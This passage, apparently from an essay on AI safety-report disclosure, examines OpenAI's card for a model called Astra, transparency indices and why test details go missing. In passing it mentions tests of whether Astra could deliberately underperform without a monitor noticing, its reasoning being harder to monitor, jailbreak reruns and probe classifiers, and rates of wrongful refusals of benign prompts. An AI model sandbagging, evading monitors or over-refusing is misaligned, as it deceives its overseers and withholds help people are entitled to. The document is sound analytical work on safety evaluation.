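OpenAI's log of changes, which records six changes on three dates in September, is better than a silent correction. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on some health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly, and it marked the correction beside the results. The log doesn't give the old scores, so a reader who had already used them can't tell from it how large the error was. The corrected card should show the old scores next to the new ones.

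New tests and products also prompted additions. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix, on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This suggests that OpenAI treats a new product built around an existing model as something to document, although none of the results compared above comes with a stated condition for repeating the test.

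OpenAI retests some safeguards when it moves to a new model. It reruns known jailbreaks, and for each model it separately trains and tunes the classifiers that run on the model's internal activations. This separate training and tuning should prevent the failure that Shire and Kim found when they replaced a model and left its probe unchanged. A customer would still want to know whether OpenAI repeats the tuning after a smaller update to the same model.

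### What transparency indices measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, compares companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. One of its tables covers the reports on leading 2025 models from eight companies. Five reports mentioned tests for biological or chemical risks, though Meta's gave no details of the method. Five mentioned cybersecurity tests, four mentioned tests for deception or other misaligned behaviour, and three mentioned tests of the model's ability to do AI research. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's reports mentioned none of these tests.

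The table also lists four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) as having run their final safety tests on the released version of the model. This disclosure is useful but weaker than naming the version. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5, one of these four models, did not identify the snapshot behind its scores, so readers have to take the company's word that it tested the released version.

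Reviews of safety reports can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report compares the model's biological and chemical results with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues found that it compares them only with the results of other Gemini models. Google may have revised the report between the two reviews, or one of the two groups may have misread it.

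The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety tests, including how companies train their models and what data they use. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 over the last two editions, according to figures that Gringras and Salahshoor cite. Reed and colleagues' impression that reports have become more detailed could still be right, since a company can describe its safety tests at greater length while revealing less about its training data. The average could also have fallen because the index added stricter criteria or less open companies.

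None of these measures would show whether a particular refusal rate is reported with its denominator. An index that checked each main result for the number of harmful cases, the number of benign cases and a dated system version would be narrower and probably easier to score consistently.

### Why details are missing

Time pressure explains shallow testing better than it explains missing numbers. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and concluded, partly for that reason, that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI could not finish some of its tests. But whoever calculated that Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign prompts must have known how many prompts there were. OpenAI also edited the card several times after the launch and could have added the number then.

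Secrecy explains some omissions well. OpenAI keeps a longer internal report on its safeguards, which includes details that could help attackers, and it shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outsiders. But secrecy is an unlikely reason to omit the number of harmless biology prompts, because OpenAI evidently saw no risk in publishing that a virology test, which is closer to dangerous knowledge, has 322 questions.

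The lack of an agreed format better explains that contrast. Developers have published capability benchmarks for years, usually with the number of questions and a human score for comparison, and STREAM asks for both. No comparable standard exists for refusal tests. OpenAI can report such details. In a test of whether Astra could deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing, it gave the number of questions (400), the number of runs per question (three) and 95% confidence intervals. The three reports from 2025 also fit this explanation, since each company included details that the others left out.

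Commercial incentives probably affect what a company emphasises more than what it includes. The Astra card contains many unflattering results, among them UK AISI's simulated attacks and the finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The overview mentions the monitoring problem prominently but leaves out UK AISI's attacks and the rise in wrongful biology refusals. It includes OpenAI's finding, from a different set of requests, that Astra gives fewer unnecessary refusals. A one-page summary has to omit most of a long report, so this is only weak evidence of deliberate selection.

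Academic papers are a useful comparison because most of their authors have no AI model to sell. More than four fifths of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full did not give the date of the test. Academics have reasons to prefer a striking claim about "AI" to a narrow one about a particular model, but they gain very little by leaving out a date. The omissions seem more likely to come from habit and from journals not asking for test dates.
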